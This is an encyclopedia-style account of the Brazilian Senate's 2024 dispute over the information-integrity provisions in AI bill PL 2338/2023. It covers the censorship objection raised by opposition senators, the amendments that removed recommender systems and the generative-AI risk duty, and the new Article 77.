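# The censorship objection to the information-integrity provisions of Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023)

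## The AI bill and what its information-integrity provisions said

PL 2338/2023 is a Brazilian bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) that sets general rules for developing and using artificial intelligence. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people, bans a few uses and puts extra duties on those who build or run high-risk systems. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024, after a late dispute over several provisions on "information integrity". The bill uses that term for an information environment that offers reliable, diverse, accurate and timely information to promote freedom of expression. Senators opposed to the government of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva argued that these provisions would let the state control speech. Marcos Rogério, a member of former president Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, led them in the negotiations.

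### From the jurists' draft to the Chamber of Deputies

In 2022 the president of the Senate appointed a commission of jurists to draft an AI law. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on the Superior Court of Justice, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes led the commission. Zanatta and Rielli (2024) describe the outcome in detail in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*. They write for Data Privacy Brasil, a research group that publicly backed the bill and whose co-director worked on the jurists' draft, so their account is sympathetic.

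Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, filed the bill in May 2023. That August the Senate created a temporary committee on AI, chaired by Carlos Viana, to examine it alongside other AI bills. Eduardo Gomes became rapporteur, the legislator who analyses the amendments and writes the version members vote on. Gomes (2024) notes in *Parecer*, his June 2024 report, that Pacheco had reused most of the jurists' text, in 45 articles. Gomes, who wrote the disputed drafts, and Rogério, their leading critic, both sit for the Liberal Party.

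Gomes began with a preliminary text in April 2024. It apparently shortened the original list of high-risk uses, since Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024), a coalition of digital-rights groups, asked the committee to restore part of that list. Gomes then presented reports on 7 June, 18 June and 4 July, each with a full replacement for Pacheco's bill, called the "substitute text". He read out a fourth report on 28 November. By then the committee had extended its term five times and Gomes had reviewed 149 amendments, according to the record of that day's meeting, Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024).

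The committee approved a further revision on 5 December, and the full Senate approved it on 10 December. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official log of the bill's progress, shows that the Senate sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025. If the deputies amend the text, it returns to the Senate.

### Risk classes, duties and regulators

A company can determine its system's risk category through a preliminary assessment, a short self-assessment done before the system goes on the market. Earlier drafts made this step compulsory. Gomes changed it to a recommended good practice in the supplementary report of 28 November, *Complementação de Voto*.

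Article 13 bans uses of "excessive risk", which Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) describes as systems whose harm to fundamental rights outweighs their potential benefits. The bans cover autonomous weapons, illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by public authorities, and systems that enable the production of child sexual abuse material. They also cover real-time biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for police work. None of the bans deals with disinformation as such.

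Article 14 lists the high-risk uses, which the bill permits under conditions. Most involve a decision about a particular person or a danger to somebody's health or safety: selecting students, hiring and firing, granting welfare benefits, ranking emergency calls, assisting judges, helping doctors diagnose patients, and driving a vehicle on public roads.

The developer or user of a high-risk system must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment before introducing it. The assessment covers the system's risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures that would reduce the risks, and how well those measures work. Companies may choose their own method, but the conclusions become public, apart from trade secrets. Companies must also be open about how they manage data and prevent discriminatory bias, as the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped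 Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024) explains. People affected by the system have a right to an explanation of its decisions, recommendations or predictions, and they can contest the result and ask for a human to review it. Article 50 sets penalties for breaking the law, which in the 2024 drafts included temporary or permanent suspension.

The bill assigns enforcement to the SIA, the national system for AI regulation and governance. Gomes had given up on a single central regulator by July 2024. Under the SIA, existing regulators such as Anatel (telecommunications), Anvisa (medicines and health products) and the Central Bank instead oversee AI in their own sectors, and the data protection authority, ANPD, coordinates them. Where an economic activity has no regulator, the ANPD has "full" power to make rules, supervise and punish, according to the bill's wording as reproduced by the news site Brasil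 de Fato. Social networks arguably have no sector regulator, in which case the ANPD would have overseen their AI systems directly.

Article 15 also lets the SIA add uses to the high-risk list by weighing the likelihood and severity of their harmful effects against criteria in the same article. The National Confederation of Industry and technology companies wanted oversight limited to the risks named in the law, while the Lula government wanted any regulator to be able to add systems as the technology changed. Gomes sided with the government in the *Complementação de Voto* of 3 December, arguing that a closed list would freeze the law and give an unfair advantage to companies whose risky uses nobody had thought to list.

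### The provisions as they stood on 28 November

Six articles of the November text extended the law to information integrity or to the algorithms that distribute information. Gomes removed three of the provisions a week later.

Article 2 listed information integrity among some twenty foundations for the development and use of AI in Brazil, alongside privacy and environmental protection. It referred to protecting and promoting the "reliability, precision and consistency" of information to strengthen free expression, access to information and other fundamental rights. Judges and regulators use such foundations to interpret the rest of a law, but Article 2 by itself imposed no duty that a company could break.

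The definition in Article 4 had no more force by itself. It described information integrity as "the result of an informational ecosystem" that makes reliable, diverse and accurate information and knowledge available in time to promote freedom of expression. Because this is a property of a whole environment, it is hard to say when a single AI system has damaged it. The two articles also have somewhat different aims, consistency in Article 2 and diversity in Article 4, and a regulator could rely on either.

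In the presentation *PL 2338/2023 Desafios para a integridade da informação*, Brant, the presidency's secretary for digital policy, traces the concept of information integrity to the United Nations, the G20 and the OECD. Brant cites a 2023 UN policy brief and a declaration from the same year, led by Canada and the Netherlands and signed by 35 countries, including Brazil. In Brant's version, the purpose of reliable information is to let people take part in public life, make informed decisions and exercise their rights, while the bill's definition names only free expression as the purpose.

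Gomes, the rapporteur, chose that ending deliberately, anticipating the censorship objection. He wrote on 28 November that the revised concept should make clear that information integrity serves free expression and that nobody should turn it into an instrument of censorship. The definition includes the first point, but the warning about censorship appears only in the accompanying report. The revision also didn't settle what the term means. Rafael Zanatta, co-author of the Data Privacy Brasil analysis and a supporter of the bill, told reporters for an article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund that specialists had no "uniform understanding" of it.

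The internet-applications item in Article 14 mattered much more in practice, although information integrity was not its subject. It classified as high-risk the AI systems that internet applications use to curate, spread, recommend and automatically distribute content. These algorithms choose what people see on YouTube, TikTok, X or Meta's networks. The item created no duty of its own, but it subjected them to all the bill's rules for high-risk systems. A platform would therefore have had to assess how its recommender affects fundamental rights, act on the risks and publish its conclusions. On the face of it, a user could also have asked why the system recommended one thing and not another. The item was unusual in a list that otherwise dealt mainly with decisions about individuals and with physical danger, because a recommender affects an entire audience.

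Article 15 set out criteria for adding uses to the high-risk list, including risk to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism. These criteria placed no immediate duties on companies, but regulators in the SIA could have used them to add systems later, and those systems would have taken on the same duties as the uses already listed. A regulator might have cited them against a system that flooded voters with fabricated news, or against one that suppressed lawful opinions, since harm to free expression also counted.

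Article 31 contained the most direct duty. Before putting a generative AI system (one that produces text, images, audio, video or code) on the market, its developer had to take steps to identify, analyse and mitigate "reasonably foreseeable risks". The article listed fundamental rights, the environment, information integrity, freedom of expression and access to information as the areas where those risks might lie. It set no standard for the accuracy of a chatbot's writing or for how much mitigation would be enough. It is also unclear how many developers the article would have covered. The sentence that Zanatta and Rielli quote has no threshold of size or risk. Yet when senators asked to narrow the obligations for general-purpose and generative AI, Gomes replied that the text already confined them to systems with "systemic risk", meaning those that could have significant harmful effects on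 individual and social rights.

Article 42 required AI companies to report serious incidents to the authority. Its closing words extended that category to serious violations of fundamental rights, information integrity, freedom of expression and the democratic process, and regulations would fill in the details. Reporting an incident did not itself require a company to withdraw anything from circulation, though it would give the authority a reason to look more closely.

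In the November text, Gomes also widened the exemption for private individuals to cover any use without an economic purpose, including use of generative systems. The law would not have applied at all to someone who used a chatbot to write a political post and made no money from it.

### When the provisions entered the bill

Little of this was new in November. The duty to report serious incidents had its own chapter in Pacheco's 2023 bill. The concept of information integrity was in the text before 28 November, since Gomes describes revising it on that date. The Article 15 criterion seems to have been written in stages, since Gomes records adding freedom of expression to the criteria in November, which implies that the other elements were already there. The internet-applications item and Article 31 probably came from the July draft or an earlier one, because neither appears among the seventeen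 main changes that Gomes listed on 28 November. This is the weakest of these inferences, because the list covered only the main changes.

Opposition to the provisions developed some time after they first appeared. Senators filed twenty amendments between 8 July and 27 November, on subjects from facial recognition to gig workers' safety. According to Gomes's summaries, none would have removed a provision on information integrity. Within five days of the reading of the November text, Rogério and others had filed several amendments to remove such provisions.

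### Whether anyone gained the power to remove content

None of the six articles gave an authority the power to order a post, video or account offline, or made it an offence to publish something false. The November text also contained no ban like those Senators Weverton and Eduardo Braga had each proposed in amendments to an older AI bill, PL 872/2021. Those amendments would have banned AI systems designed to spread fake news, or the use of AI to share it on any digital platform.

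The provisions would have given regulators influence over AI systems. A platform with a high-risk recommender would have had to reduce the risks it found, and the supervising authority could have judged its efforts inadequate and imposed penalties. Reducing a risk to fundamental rights could mean changing which material the recommender promotes or demotes. For a chatbot under Article 31, it might mean refusing some questions or rewriting some answers. The articles did not specify how far an authority could go in dictating changes, and much would have depended on regulations not yet written.

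## Why opposition senators saw a route to censorship

No senator set out the whole objection in a single speech. Marcos Rogério supplied the core of it in December 2024, while Eduardo Girão of the Novo party and Esperidião Amin of the Progressistas party turned their fire on the regulators. Combined, their remarks make an argument in four steps:

1. "Integrity", "reliability" and "precision" have no fixed meaning when applied to information.
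2. Somebody with public authority will therefore have to decide which information meets the standard.
3. Regulators can add uses of AI to the high-risk list, so their reach can grow without a new vote in Congress.
4. Platforms that run those systems will end up answering to the state for the content they carry.

### Vague words and a "ministry of truth"

Rogério spoke on 5 December, shortly before the committee approved the bill. Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) records that he read out the Article 2 wording and said it left room for every kind of interpretation and control. He argued that integrity is a relative concept and asked who would have the power to say what is reliable, precise or consistent. He accepted that precision is a fair concern for the technology but objected to applying it to content.

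Rogério then said that Brazil had recently created "a kind of 'ministry of truth'", a government body to judge what is information and what is fake news, but he did not name it. He feared that the AI bill would create another, or confirm what the executive had already done. The phrase comes from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the Ministry of Truth rewrites the past to suit the ruling party. Rogério did not use the word "censorship" in this speech.

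His question about who decides is a good one, because the bill defined information integrity using terms that raise the same question. But he asked it about a provision that imposed no duty. It applies more strongly to Articles 15 and 31 of the November text, under which regulators could have attached obligations and penalties to the concept.

He had made the objection in more legal terms in a written amendment three days earlier. Rogério (2024), in *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, proposed that only "specific legislation" could regulate the circulation of online content where free expression might be harmed, including the use of AI to moderate and recommend content. He relied on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that forms part of Brazilian law. Article 19 permits restrictions on expression that meet what lawyers call a three-part test. A clear law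 must set out the restriction in advance. The restriction must pursue a legitimate aim, such as protecting fundamental rights or public order, and it must be necessary and proportionate to that aim.

Rogério based nearly all of his case on the requirement of a clear law, which he read as ruling out restrictions made by "infralegal" norms. These are rules that rank below a statute, such as a regulator's resolutions. He did not argue that protecting information integrity was an illegitimate aim or that the bill's duties were disproportionate.

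This is the most careful form of the objection, but it does not fully support his conclusion. The AI bill would have been a law passed by Congress, and the Covenant does not require a separate statute devoted to speech. The argument is strongest where the bill left the substance to regulators, as it did with new high-risk uses. As drafted, the amendment would even have stopped a regulator from making rules against AI moderation that suppressed lawful opinions, since those too would be rules about moderation.

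### Girão, Amin and the regulators

In the floor debate of 10 December, transcribed in Senado Federal's *179ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária* (2024), Girão called the high-risk classification very vague and said it would let the government intervene directly in online content. He suggested, half as a question, that this was "disguised censorship" that might come later. He also feared that the executive could make rules without the approval of Congress. He cited a recent poll, without naming it, in which 61% of Brazilians were afraid to speak on social networks.

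By that date Gomes had deleted the internet-applications item and the information-integrity criterion in Article 15. Girão complained that senators had not yet seen the final wording, and his charge fit the November text better than the one before the Senate. He still had a point about the open list, because regulators could still add uses to it and could conceivably have brought recommender systems back under another criterion.

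Amin objected to the SIA. He told the Senate that when he saw the acronym, he thought he was watching the birth of Orwell's Big Brother, "naked, toothless and atheist". His requests were more modest. He argued that under the constitution only the president can initiate the creation of such a body, so the bill should only authorise it. He also wanted a list of uses that would not count as high-risk, such as narrow procedural tasks, because he thought "high risk" would always be a subjective expression. He did not mention information integrity or censorship. Magno Malta of the Liberal Party also feared the SIA, but partly for almost the opposite reason, because he thought Brazil's existing agencies fail to supervise anything.

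### How the objection grew from June to December

The public resistance began as a dispute about the schedule. At the committee meeting of 18 June, according to Senado Federal's *16ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), Rogério asked for time to study the bill and propose amendments. Marcos Pontes, a Liberal Party senator and the committee's vice-chair, wanted new hearings because the earlier ones had dealt with a substantially different text. He also warned that technology companies could easily move abroad. Neither senator raised censorship in that opening discussion.

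Carlos Viana, the committee's chair, raised the subject himself, saying that the report stayed well away from fake news and that restrictions on opinion had no place in a debate about this bill. He also complained that participants who had already submitted 40 amendments were now offering 40 or 50 more, and suspected that some people were raising unrelated topics to delay the vote. Gomes, equally suspicious, compared the alarm to an old campaign by gas suppliers, whose cartoons showed people electrocuted by power lines.

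Viana's assurance was too strong. In the report he read out that same day, Gomes warned that recommender systems on large platforms could bias political debate and shut users into closed groups. He also wrote that the principles in his text drew on two amendments to PL 872/2021, apparently the Weverton and Braga proposals, about banning AI systems designed to violate information integrity. Even without the ban, senators had some basis for suspecting that the integrity wording came from a measure against fake news.

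The suspicion was public by 4 July. Senado Federal's *20ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) shows Gomes opening with a list of what the committee was not voting on, starting with the Fake News Bill. He said he had spent the previous hours talking about such matters. Viana dismissed some press coverage as fiction. Amin, who was not a committee member, came because he feared the bill was absorbing questions that belonged in other laws. He said Gomes's remarks reassured him but, citing Saint Thomas, he would wait to see the text.

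Gomes's one concession on content that day was to treat AI systems that distribute content on a large scale as high-risk only where they could pose significant risks to the foundations of the law. If information integrity was already one of those foundations, as seems likely, the change tied recommender systems more closely to the disputed concept. He rejected most of the amendments to the risk lists, including proposals by Rogério, Carlos Portinho and Laércio Oliveira that he later grouped with the December amendments on the internet-applications item. Resistance to that item therefore dates from early July at the latest, well before anyone spoke in committee of a ministry of truth.

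The number of amendments rose from 56 to 129 between the two meetings. Viana had planned the committee's vote for 9 July, but it took place five months later. He told the Senate in December that he had suspended a session because of a "great clash" over possible rules for social networks, so that Gomes could remove the disputed points. He said he had agreed with the objectors.

Rodrigo Pacheco then gave senators a few more days before the floor vote, partly at Girão's request. On 10 December Girão asked for another debate and proposed eleven organisations to take part. The list included associations for software, data centres, online commerce and agribusiness, but no free-speech group. Pacheco refused, citing 26 public hearings and a debate on the Senate floor in June.

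### How coordinated the opposition was

The parliamentary opposition was plainly organised, as oppositions ordinarily are. After the November text came out, Rogério, Mecias de Jesus of Republicanos and Izalci Lucas of the Liberal Party all filed amendments to take internet applications off the high-risk list. On 10 December, Gomes thanked Rogério for conducting the negotiations on behalf of the Liberal Party.

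The senators' positions differed, however. On 10 December, Pontes listed his remaining worries about the bill, from obsolete risk categories to copyright, and none concerned freedom of speech. Girão spoke mostly about investment, data mining and the hurried procedure. Damares Alves of Republicanos backed an amendment from Lula's Workers' Party to protect children from risky AI systems. She said the amendment's supporters had come under heavy pressure that day, without saying from whom, and insisted that the aim had not been to curtail any freedom.

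Gomes's complaints in July suggest that claims about a hidden Fake News Bill were circulating outside the Senate. The debates do not show who started these claims, or whether the parties promoted them in official statements and social media posts. There is evidence of a coordinated negotiation, but not enough to tell whether there was also a coordinated public campaign.

### Why the charge carried weight

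The Fake News Bill, PL 2630/2020, proposed rules and limits for social networks. Alessandro Vieira wrote it and the Senate approved it, but it stalled in the Chamber of Deputies, where it was with a working group by July 2024. An AI bill that covered platforms' recommender systems and mentioned information integrity could easily look like a second attempt to regulate social networks.

The Supreme Court was meanwhile deciding whether a protection for platforms in the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law, was constitutional. Under this protection, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. Rogério, who had taken part in the debates on the 2014 law as a deputy, linked the case to the AI bill in his speech of 5 December. He said only elected representatives could legitimately regulate these questions.

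A few hours before the AI debate on 10 December, Girão accused the court's judges of legislating, invading the powers of others and censoring. Plínio Valério replied that he believed Brazil was already a dictatorship. Senators who saw the court this way had reason to worry even about Article 2, because judges could use it to guide their rulings.

The bill's defenders saw the same distrust as a reason to pass a law. Gomes argued in July that having no law was the worst regulation of all, because it left a few people in command of everyone. On 10 December, Vieira said that courts cannot refuse to decide cases brought to them, so judges fill the gaps that Congress leaves. He added that senators then make speeches against "the Xandão of the day", a reference to the nickname of the Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes.

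### The replies, and how they fit the text

Humberto Costa of the Workers' Party called the disagreement over information integrity artificial. He said on 5 December that the bill dealt with those who produce AI, not with fake news or the people who spread it. He gave the example of someone who asks an AI system for an article and gets unreliable information. In his view, the maker of the product is responsible, and a paying customer should receive something sound and true.

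This argument works fairly well for Article 31, which applied to developers of generative AI, but not for the internet-applications item, because recommender systems spread what other people have written. Costa said on 10 December that he would have liked social networks on the high-risk list. By promising the customer "true" information, he also raised Rogério's question again, since somebody has to judge whether a developer has delivered it.

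Other supporters undercut Costa's distinction. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, praised the integrity principle on 5 December as a way to fight deepfakes and the spread of lies. Viana had said in June that the report had nothing to do with fake news. Just before the committee voted, he told it that only people who manipulate fake news fail to defend information integrity, and that the bill would help end the irresponsible misuse of information online. An opponent could fairly ask how the bill would do that without affecting what people post.

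Viana gave the broadest denial on the floor five days later. He said there was "not one line" in the bill about censoring what people write on social networks, and that people remained free to publish their opinions. He was right about the wording. But in the same speech he asked why a law should not oblige AI developers to build systems that automatically remove offensive content, or content that encourages a teenager to commit suicide. The bill contained no such obligation, but this was the kind of indirect control the opposition feared.

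After the vote, Vieira said that the words "fear", "doubt" and "censorship" had no connection with the approved text and reflected ignorance of the technology. His claim covered only the text as amended, so it does not rebut Rogério's case against the November version.

Viana and Vieira have the stronger argument on direct removal, since neither version provided for it. The "ministry of truth" comparison also fails, because nobody would have ruled on whether an individual statement was true.

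The concern about indirect pressure is harder to dismiss. Under the November text, if a platform's impact assessment showed that its recommender spread election rumours quickly, and the regulator judged the company's response too weak, the regulator could have imposed penalties. The easiest way to avoid them might have been to demote political posts in general, including lawful ones, even if no official had named a specific post. The assessment also had to weigh freedom of expression, so a regulator could equally have faulted the company for demoting too much. The bill did not specify which risk should take priority when the two conflicted, and Rogério did not want regulators to make that decision for recommender systems.

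## How the text changed between 28 November and 10 December 2024

Gomes dropped the most disputed provisions within a week of reading them out. By the committee vote on 5 December, he had deleted the internet-applications item, the Article 15 criterion and all of Article 31, and had added an Article 77 drafted by Rogério. Information integrity remained in the bill as a foundation, as a defined term and in the rule on serious incidents. The full Senate changed none of this on 10 December.

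### From the November reading to the committee vote

On 28 November Gomes still defended the provisions. In the meeting transcribed in Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião* (2024), he said that regulators should consider fundamental rights such as freedom of expression when classifying systems as high-risk. He also called information integrity inseparable from free expression exercised with responsibility. Viana ruled that Rogério's two requests to postpone the debate and the vote were moot. He gave senators until 2 December to propose amendments and scheduled the vote for 3 December.

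Senators filed 49 more amendments, numbered 150 to 198. Gomes issued a revised report on 3 December, but the committee did not vote that day. Rodrigo Cunha of the Podemos party later said that the delay had given senators the time they needed.

The committee met again on Thursday 5 December. The minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), show that eight senators spoke and the meeting lasted 78 minutes. Viana announced a consensus and held a symbolic vote, and nobody asked to register a vote against. In a symbolic vote, senators who agree stay as they are, and the clerks record names only if someone asks.

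All three deletions and Article 77 therefore date from 5 December at the latest. Some, perhaps all, were probably already in the 3 December revision. In Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião* (2024), the transcript of the 5 December meeting, Gomes announces a "brief correction" and then lists his earlier reports as those of June, July and 28 November. He leaves out the 3 December report, which suggests that he was reading it aloud with late changes. His summary also mentions the Article 15 deletion twice, first by itself and then with Article 31, possibly because the text was edited in two rounds.

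### What Gomes deleted and what he kept

| Provision | 28 November | 5 and 10 December | Amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2, foundation | Information integrity among the foundations of the law | Kept | 201, to remove it, rejected |
| Article 4, definition | Information integrity defined | Kept | 201 rejected |
| Article 14, internet-applications item | Systems that recommend or distribute content are high-risk | Deleted | 153 accepted in part; 165 and 183 accepted; 217, to restore it, rejected |
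| Article 15, criterion | Regulators may cite risks to information integrity, free expression, democracy and pluralism | Deleted | 153 accepted in part; 218, to restore it, rejected |
| Article 31 | Developers of generative AI must assess and reduce risks before release | Deleted | 153 accepted in part; 218, to restore it, rejected |
| Article 42, serious incidents | Companies must report serious violations of information integrity | Kept | 154 and 201 rejected |
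| Article 77 | Absent | Added | 157 accepted |

The table uses the numbers cited in committee, which differ from those in the floor transcript in two places. In committee on 5 December, Gomes placed the criterion in item X of Article 15 and the incident rule in Article 42. On the floor on 10 December, he cited item XI and Article 41. Deleting Article 31 would lower the number of every later article by one, which probably explains the change from 42 to 41. The change from item X to item XI may be a slip, since he was clearly describing the same criterion. The numbers could have changed again after the vote, because staff attached a revised text on 19 December, according to the Senate's official log.

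Most of the deletions came from Rogério's Amendment 153. Gomes accepted it in part, taking internet applications off the high-risk list and removing the criterion from Article 15. He also deleted Article 31, in keeping with those changes. Amendments 165, by Mecias de Jesus, and 183, by Izalci Lucas, also targeted the internet-applications item. Gomes accepted both in full, but the committee's paperwork listed them as partly accepted and he had to correct this on the floor. He rejected Amendment 154, which apparently would have cut the closing words of Article 42.

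Article 31 covered developers of generative AI, whatever their product was for. It was never part of the high-risk list, but it disappeared together with two provisions that were. Gomes deleted more of the article than the censorship objection required. It had also obliged developers to look for risks to fundamental rights in general and to the environment, and neither was part of Rogério's argument.

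Gomes made the Article 15 deletion in the name of free expression, but it also removed the ground on which a regulator could have acted against a system that suppressed lawful opinions.

Rogério overstated the changes on 5 December, when he read the Article 2 wording to the committee and said it had been removed. The wording was still in the bill, as Gomes confirmed on 10 December.

### Gomes's reasons

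Gomes gave two reasons for dropping the internet-applications item. The first was that it was "excessively generic" and that this technical imprecision could have unwanted effects on important sectors, including some tied to the protection of fundamental rights. The second was that freedom of expression is a basic premise of any democratic society and that nobody could ever be allowed to use his text against it. He gave only the second reason for Article 15 and Article 31.

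The first reason has some merit, because "internet applications" could have covered a music service or a newspaper's website as well as a social network. But a provision that is too broad can be narrowed, and Gomes rejected Amendments 177 and 179, each of which would have kept or reworded the item. He also rejected Amendment 189, which would have limited the category to large-scale distribution of content by services that minors can use or that affect minors' rights. He answered that Article 13 already protected children by banning systems that enable sexual abuse material, but that ban has little to do with what a recommender shows a teenager.

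He kept the wording in Article 42 because it concerned reporting serious incidents. The distinction is reasonable, since a duty to report an incident gives a company less reason to suppress content in advance than a duty to prevent one.

The text also changed for political reasons. Brasil de Fato quotes Randolfe Rodrigues as saying that Gomes had agreed to exclude a "somewhat confusing" provision to build unity, and that this did not harm the principle of information integrity. Rogério told the same outlet that the text had improved from his point of view, though some points still needed care. Izalci said on 10 December that removing several points had made the agreement possible.

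Gomes refused the opposition's request to close the high-risk list, so regulators could still add uses to it. But he accepted that they had too much discretion. He used part of Amendment 172, also by Mecias de Jesus, to strengthen their duty under Article 16 to justify and account for any use they add.

### What Article 77 does

Article 77, as Zanatta and Rielli give it, reproduces the rule Rogério proposed on 2 December. Under this rule, only "specific legislation" can regulate the circulation of online content, including its moderation and recommendation by AI, where free expression may be affected.

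Gomes described the clause as a way to prevent interpretations of the law that would restrict free expression. Its wording goes beyond guiding judges and reserves a whole subject for Congress, including rules that would protect lawful opinions.

Article 77 restricts regulators, not companies, so platforms can still moderate and rank posts under their own rules. Congress can also still regulate recommender systems by passing a law on the subject.

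### A social network's recommendation algorithm

If a social network used AI to choose the videos each user saw next, the November text classified that system as high-risk from the start, with all the resulting duties for the company and rights for users.

Under the December text, none of this follows automatically. That text removed the internet-applications item, the thirteenth entry in Article 14. A general video recommender fits none of the twelve remaining entries, but a narrower system might. For example, if the network also ran a service that screened job applicants, that service would fall under the entry on recruitment because of its effect on employment.

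Users of the video feed keep the rights that the bill applies to all AI systems, regardless of risk. They must be told that they are dealing with AI, and they are protected against unlawful discrimination and misuse of their personal data. The company might also have to report a serious violation of information integrity under Article 42. But the bill leaves the details of such reports to regulation, and Article 77 could prevent a regulator from defining those violations in a way that involves the circulation of posts. The words that Gomes kept in Article 42 may therefore affect social networks less than they seem to.

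Article 15 still allows a regulator to add systems to the high-risk list, but the regulator could no longer cite the deleted criterion to put the recommender back on it. The regulator also could not rely on audience size alone, because Gomes had removed large scale as a criterion in November, arguing that most AI systems are trained on large volumes of data.

Harm to children looks like the most promising route. When Gomes rejected Amendments 240 and 243, which dealt partly with AI systems that pose risks to minors, he said Articles 13 to 16 already covered the matter. Those articles include the power to add high-risk uses. A regulator could cite his statement and argue that an addictive feed endangers young users.

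Article 77 would then be the main obstacle, and the regulator's two possible replies are not very convincing. It might say that a high-risk label only obliges a company to examine its own system and does not dictate which posts to show, but a company can hardly reduce the risks of a recommender without changing what it recommends. It might also argue that the AI law is itself the "specific legislation" that Article 77 requires, but if a general power in the AI law were specific enough, the article would exclude almost nothing. The regulator's addition to the list would also be a rule made below the level of statute, which is the kind Rogério wanted to exclude.

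A regulator probably could not classify a platform's video recommender as high-risk because of the content it spreads. It would have a better chance with a system that has little to do with circulating content, such as one that sets pay for people who make videos for the platform. Courts would have to draw the line between the two.

### A general-purpose chatbot

The changes had a different effect on a chatbot that answers questions on any subject, including elections and vaccines. The November text did not treat such a chatbot as high-risk merely because it could discuss politics. But Article 31 required the developer to look for foreseeable problems, such as invented polling dates, before putting it on the market, and to take steps against them. The developer also had to consider whether the chatbot might refuse lawful political questions, because the article covered free expression and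 access to information.

The December text drops that general duty, but the developer still has others. If the chatbot poses systemic risk, Article 30 requires technical documentation and instructions that other companies can understand. Text or images the chatbot generates must carry an identifier of their origin, as far as the technology allows. The developer must also report serious incidents. An employer's use of the chatbot to screen job applicants counts as high-risk. Zanatta and Rielli also read Article 13 as banning language models that play a character and encourage users to harm themselves.

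Article 77 probably protects chatbots from regulators less than it protects recommender systems. A chatbot's answer in a private conversation may not count as content circulating online, though it might once the user posts it. Regulators might therefore have more freedom to add particular uses of chatbots, such as companions for children, to the high-risk list.

Senator Nelsinho Trad proposed rules for "interactive" AI in Amendment 149. Gomes replied that the subject needed fuller debate and instead added Article 78, under which the SIA would periodically study whether the law needs updating.

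### The floor vote of 10 December

After the committee vote, both sides expected to debate Amendments 153 and 157 again on the Senate floor. Randolfe had said on 5 December that he wanted to reopen them there, and Rogério said he was ready. Senators usually do this by requesting a separate vote, which lets them decide on one amendment or passage apart from the rest of a bill.

Senators filed 45 amendments for the floor stage, and one author withdrew 14 of them. Amendment 201 would have removed every mention of information integrity, on the grounds that the subject did not belong in a law on AI. Amendment 217 would have restored the internet-applications item, and Amendment 218 would have restored the Article 15 criterion and Article 31. Gomes recommended rejecting all three, largely because the committee had already settled these questions. He also opposed Amendment 235, a sixteen-article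 replacement for the whole bill, with its own rules on recommending content.

According to the Senate's floor transcript, Gomes said that the parties had agreed, when Pacheco postponed the floor vote, to withdraw all requests for separate votes. He argued that the Chamber of Deputies would revise the bill and that the Senate could discuss it again in the first half of 2025. Carlos Portinho, the Liberal Party's leader in the Senate, asked whether the agreement applied to everybody, and withdrew his request when Gomes confirmed that it did.

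The presiding senator, Weverton, named three withdrawn requests for separate votes: one from Portinho on copyright, one from the Workers' Party on risks to minors, and one from Amin's party on high-risk criteria and the regulators' powers. In practice, the agreement kept the government's allies from contesting Gomes's deletions and the opposition from contesting the copyright chapter. Humberto Costa of the Workers' Party said it would be very good if there were no separate votes, because the copyright rules were essential.

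Amin did win one change to Article 44, which had created the SIA outright. Gomes reworded it so that the executive "is authorised" to establish the SIA. The power to add high-risk uses would therefore belong to a system that the government does not have to set up. Gomes also promised to use some of Amin's suggestions about what should not count as high-risk, but Weverton put only the change to Article 44 to the vote.

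The Senate then approved Amendment 199 by a symbolic vote, and the remaining amendments lapsed. Weverton recorded three votes against, from Cleitinho, Girão and Hamilton Mourão, who had been Bolsonaro's vice-president. A few minutes later, Magno Malta asked for his opposition to be registered too. Cleitinho and Mourão did not speak in the debate. Rogério, who had negotiated the changes, did not register a vote against the bill. Because the vote was symbolic, the senators in favour were not counted, and no senator ever had to vote by name on information integrity.

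## How critics responded and what happened in the Chamber of Deputies

The digital-rights groups that criticised Gomes's deletions also wanted his bill to pass. Zanatta and Rielli report that on 5 December he counted Coalizão Direitos na Rede among its supporters, alongside the banking federation Febraban and the São Paulo industry federation FIESP. Some critics said the bill had never regulated speech, so nothing had needed fixing. Others objected mainly that social networks had escaped scrutiny, or that the bill was weaker without its integrity criteria.

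### Whether the bill had regulated speech at all

Bia Barbosa coordinates advocacy in Latin America for the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders. In an interview carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, she told the news outlet Núcleo that nobody should see information integrity as a tool to force platforms to moderate individual content. She saw the aim as making the systems themselves more reliable. Martins (2025) makes a similar argument in *Brazil’s AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump*, writing that right-wing politicians were quick to apply the "censorship label" to a bill that regulates neither content nor discourse.

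They are right that no authority could have ordered a post offline. But Barbosa's distinction between systems and content is hard to maintain for a recommender, because it only ranks other people's posts. Reporters Without Borders complained in the same week that pressure from technology companies and far-right parties had led to the removal of AI systems that moderate and recommend content from the law's scope. The two positions are compatible, since a law can require a platform to examine its moderation system without specifying what to remove. Still, the group clearly expected the law to cover moderation, which was what Rogério objected to.

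Some of the press coverage probably made his case easier to argue. Núcleo said that, "in simpler terms", the bill's definition of information integrity demanded that AI systems reflect reality. Agência Brasil, the public news agency, said the disputed passages required AI systems to combat disinformation, in a report that Brasil de Fato republished. The bill contained neither duty. A senator who had read only these summaries could reasonably have asked who would decide what reality is.

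### What social networks escaped

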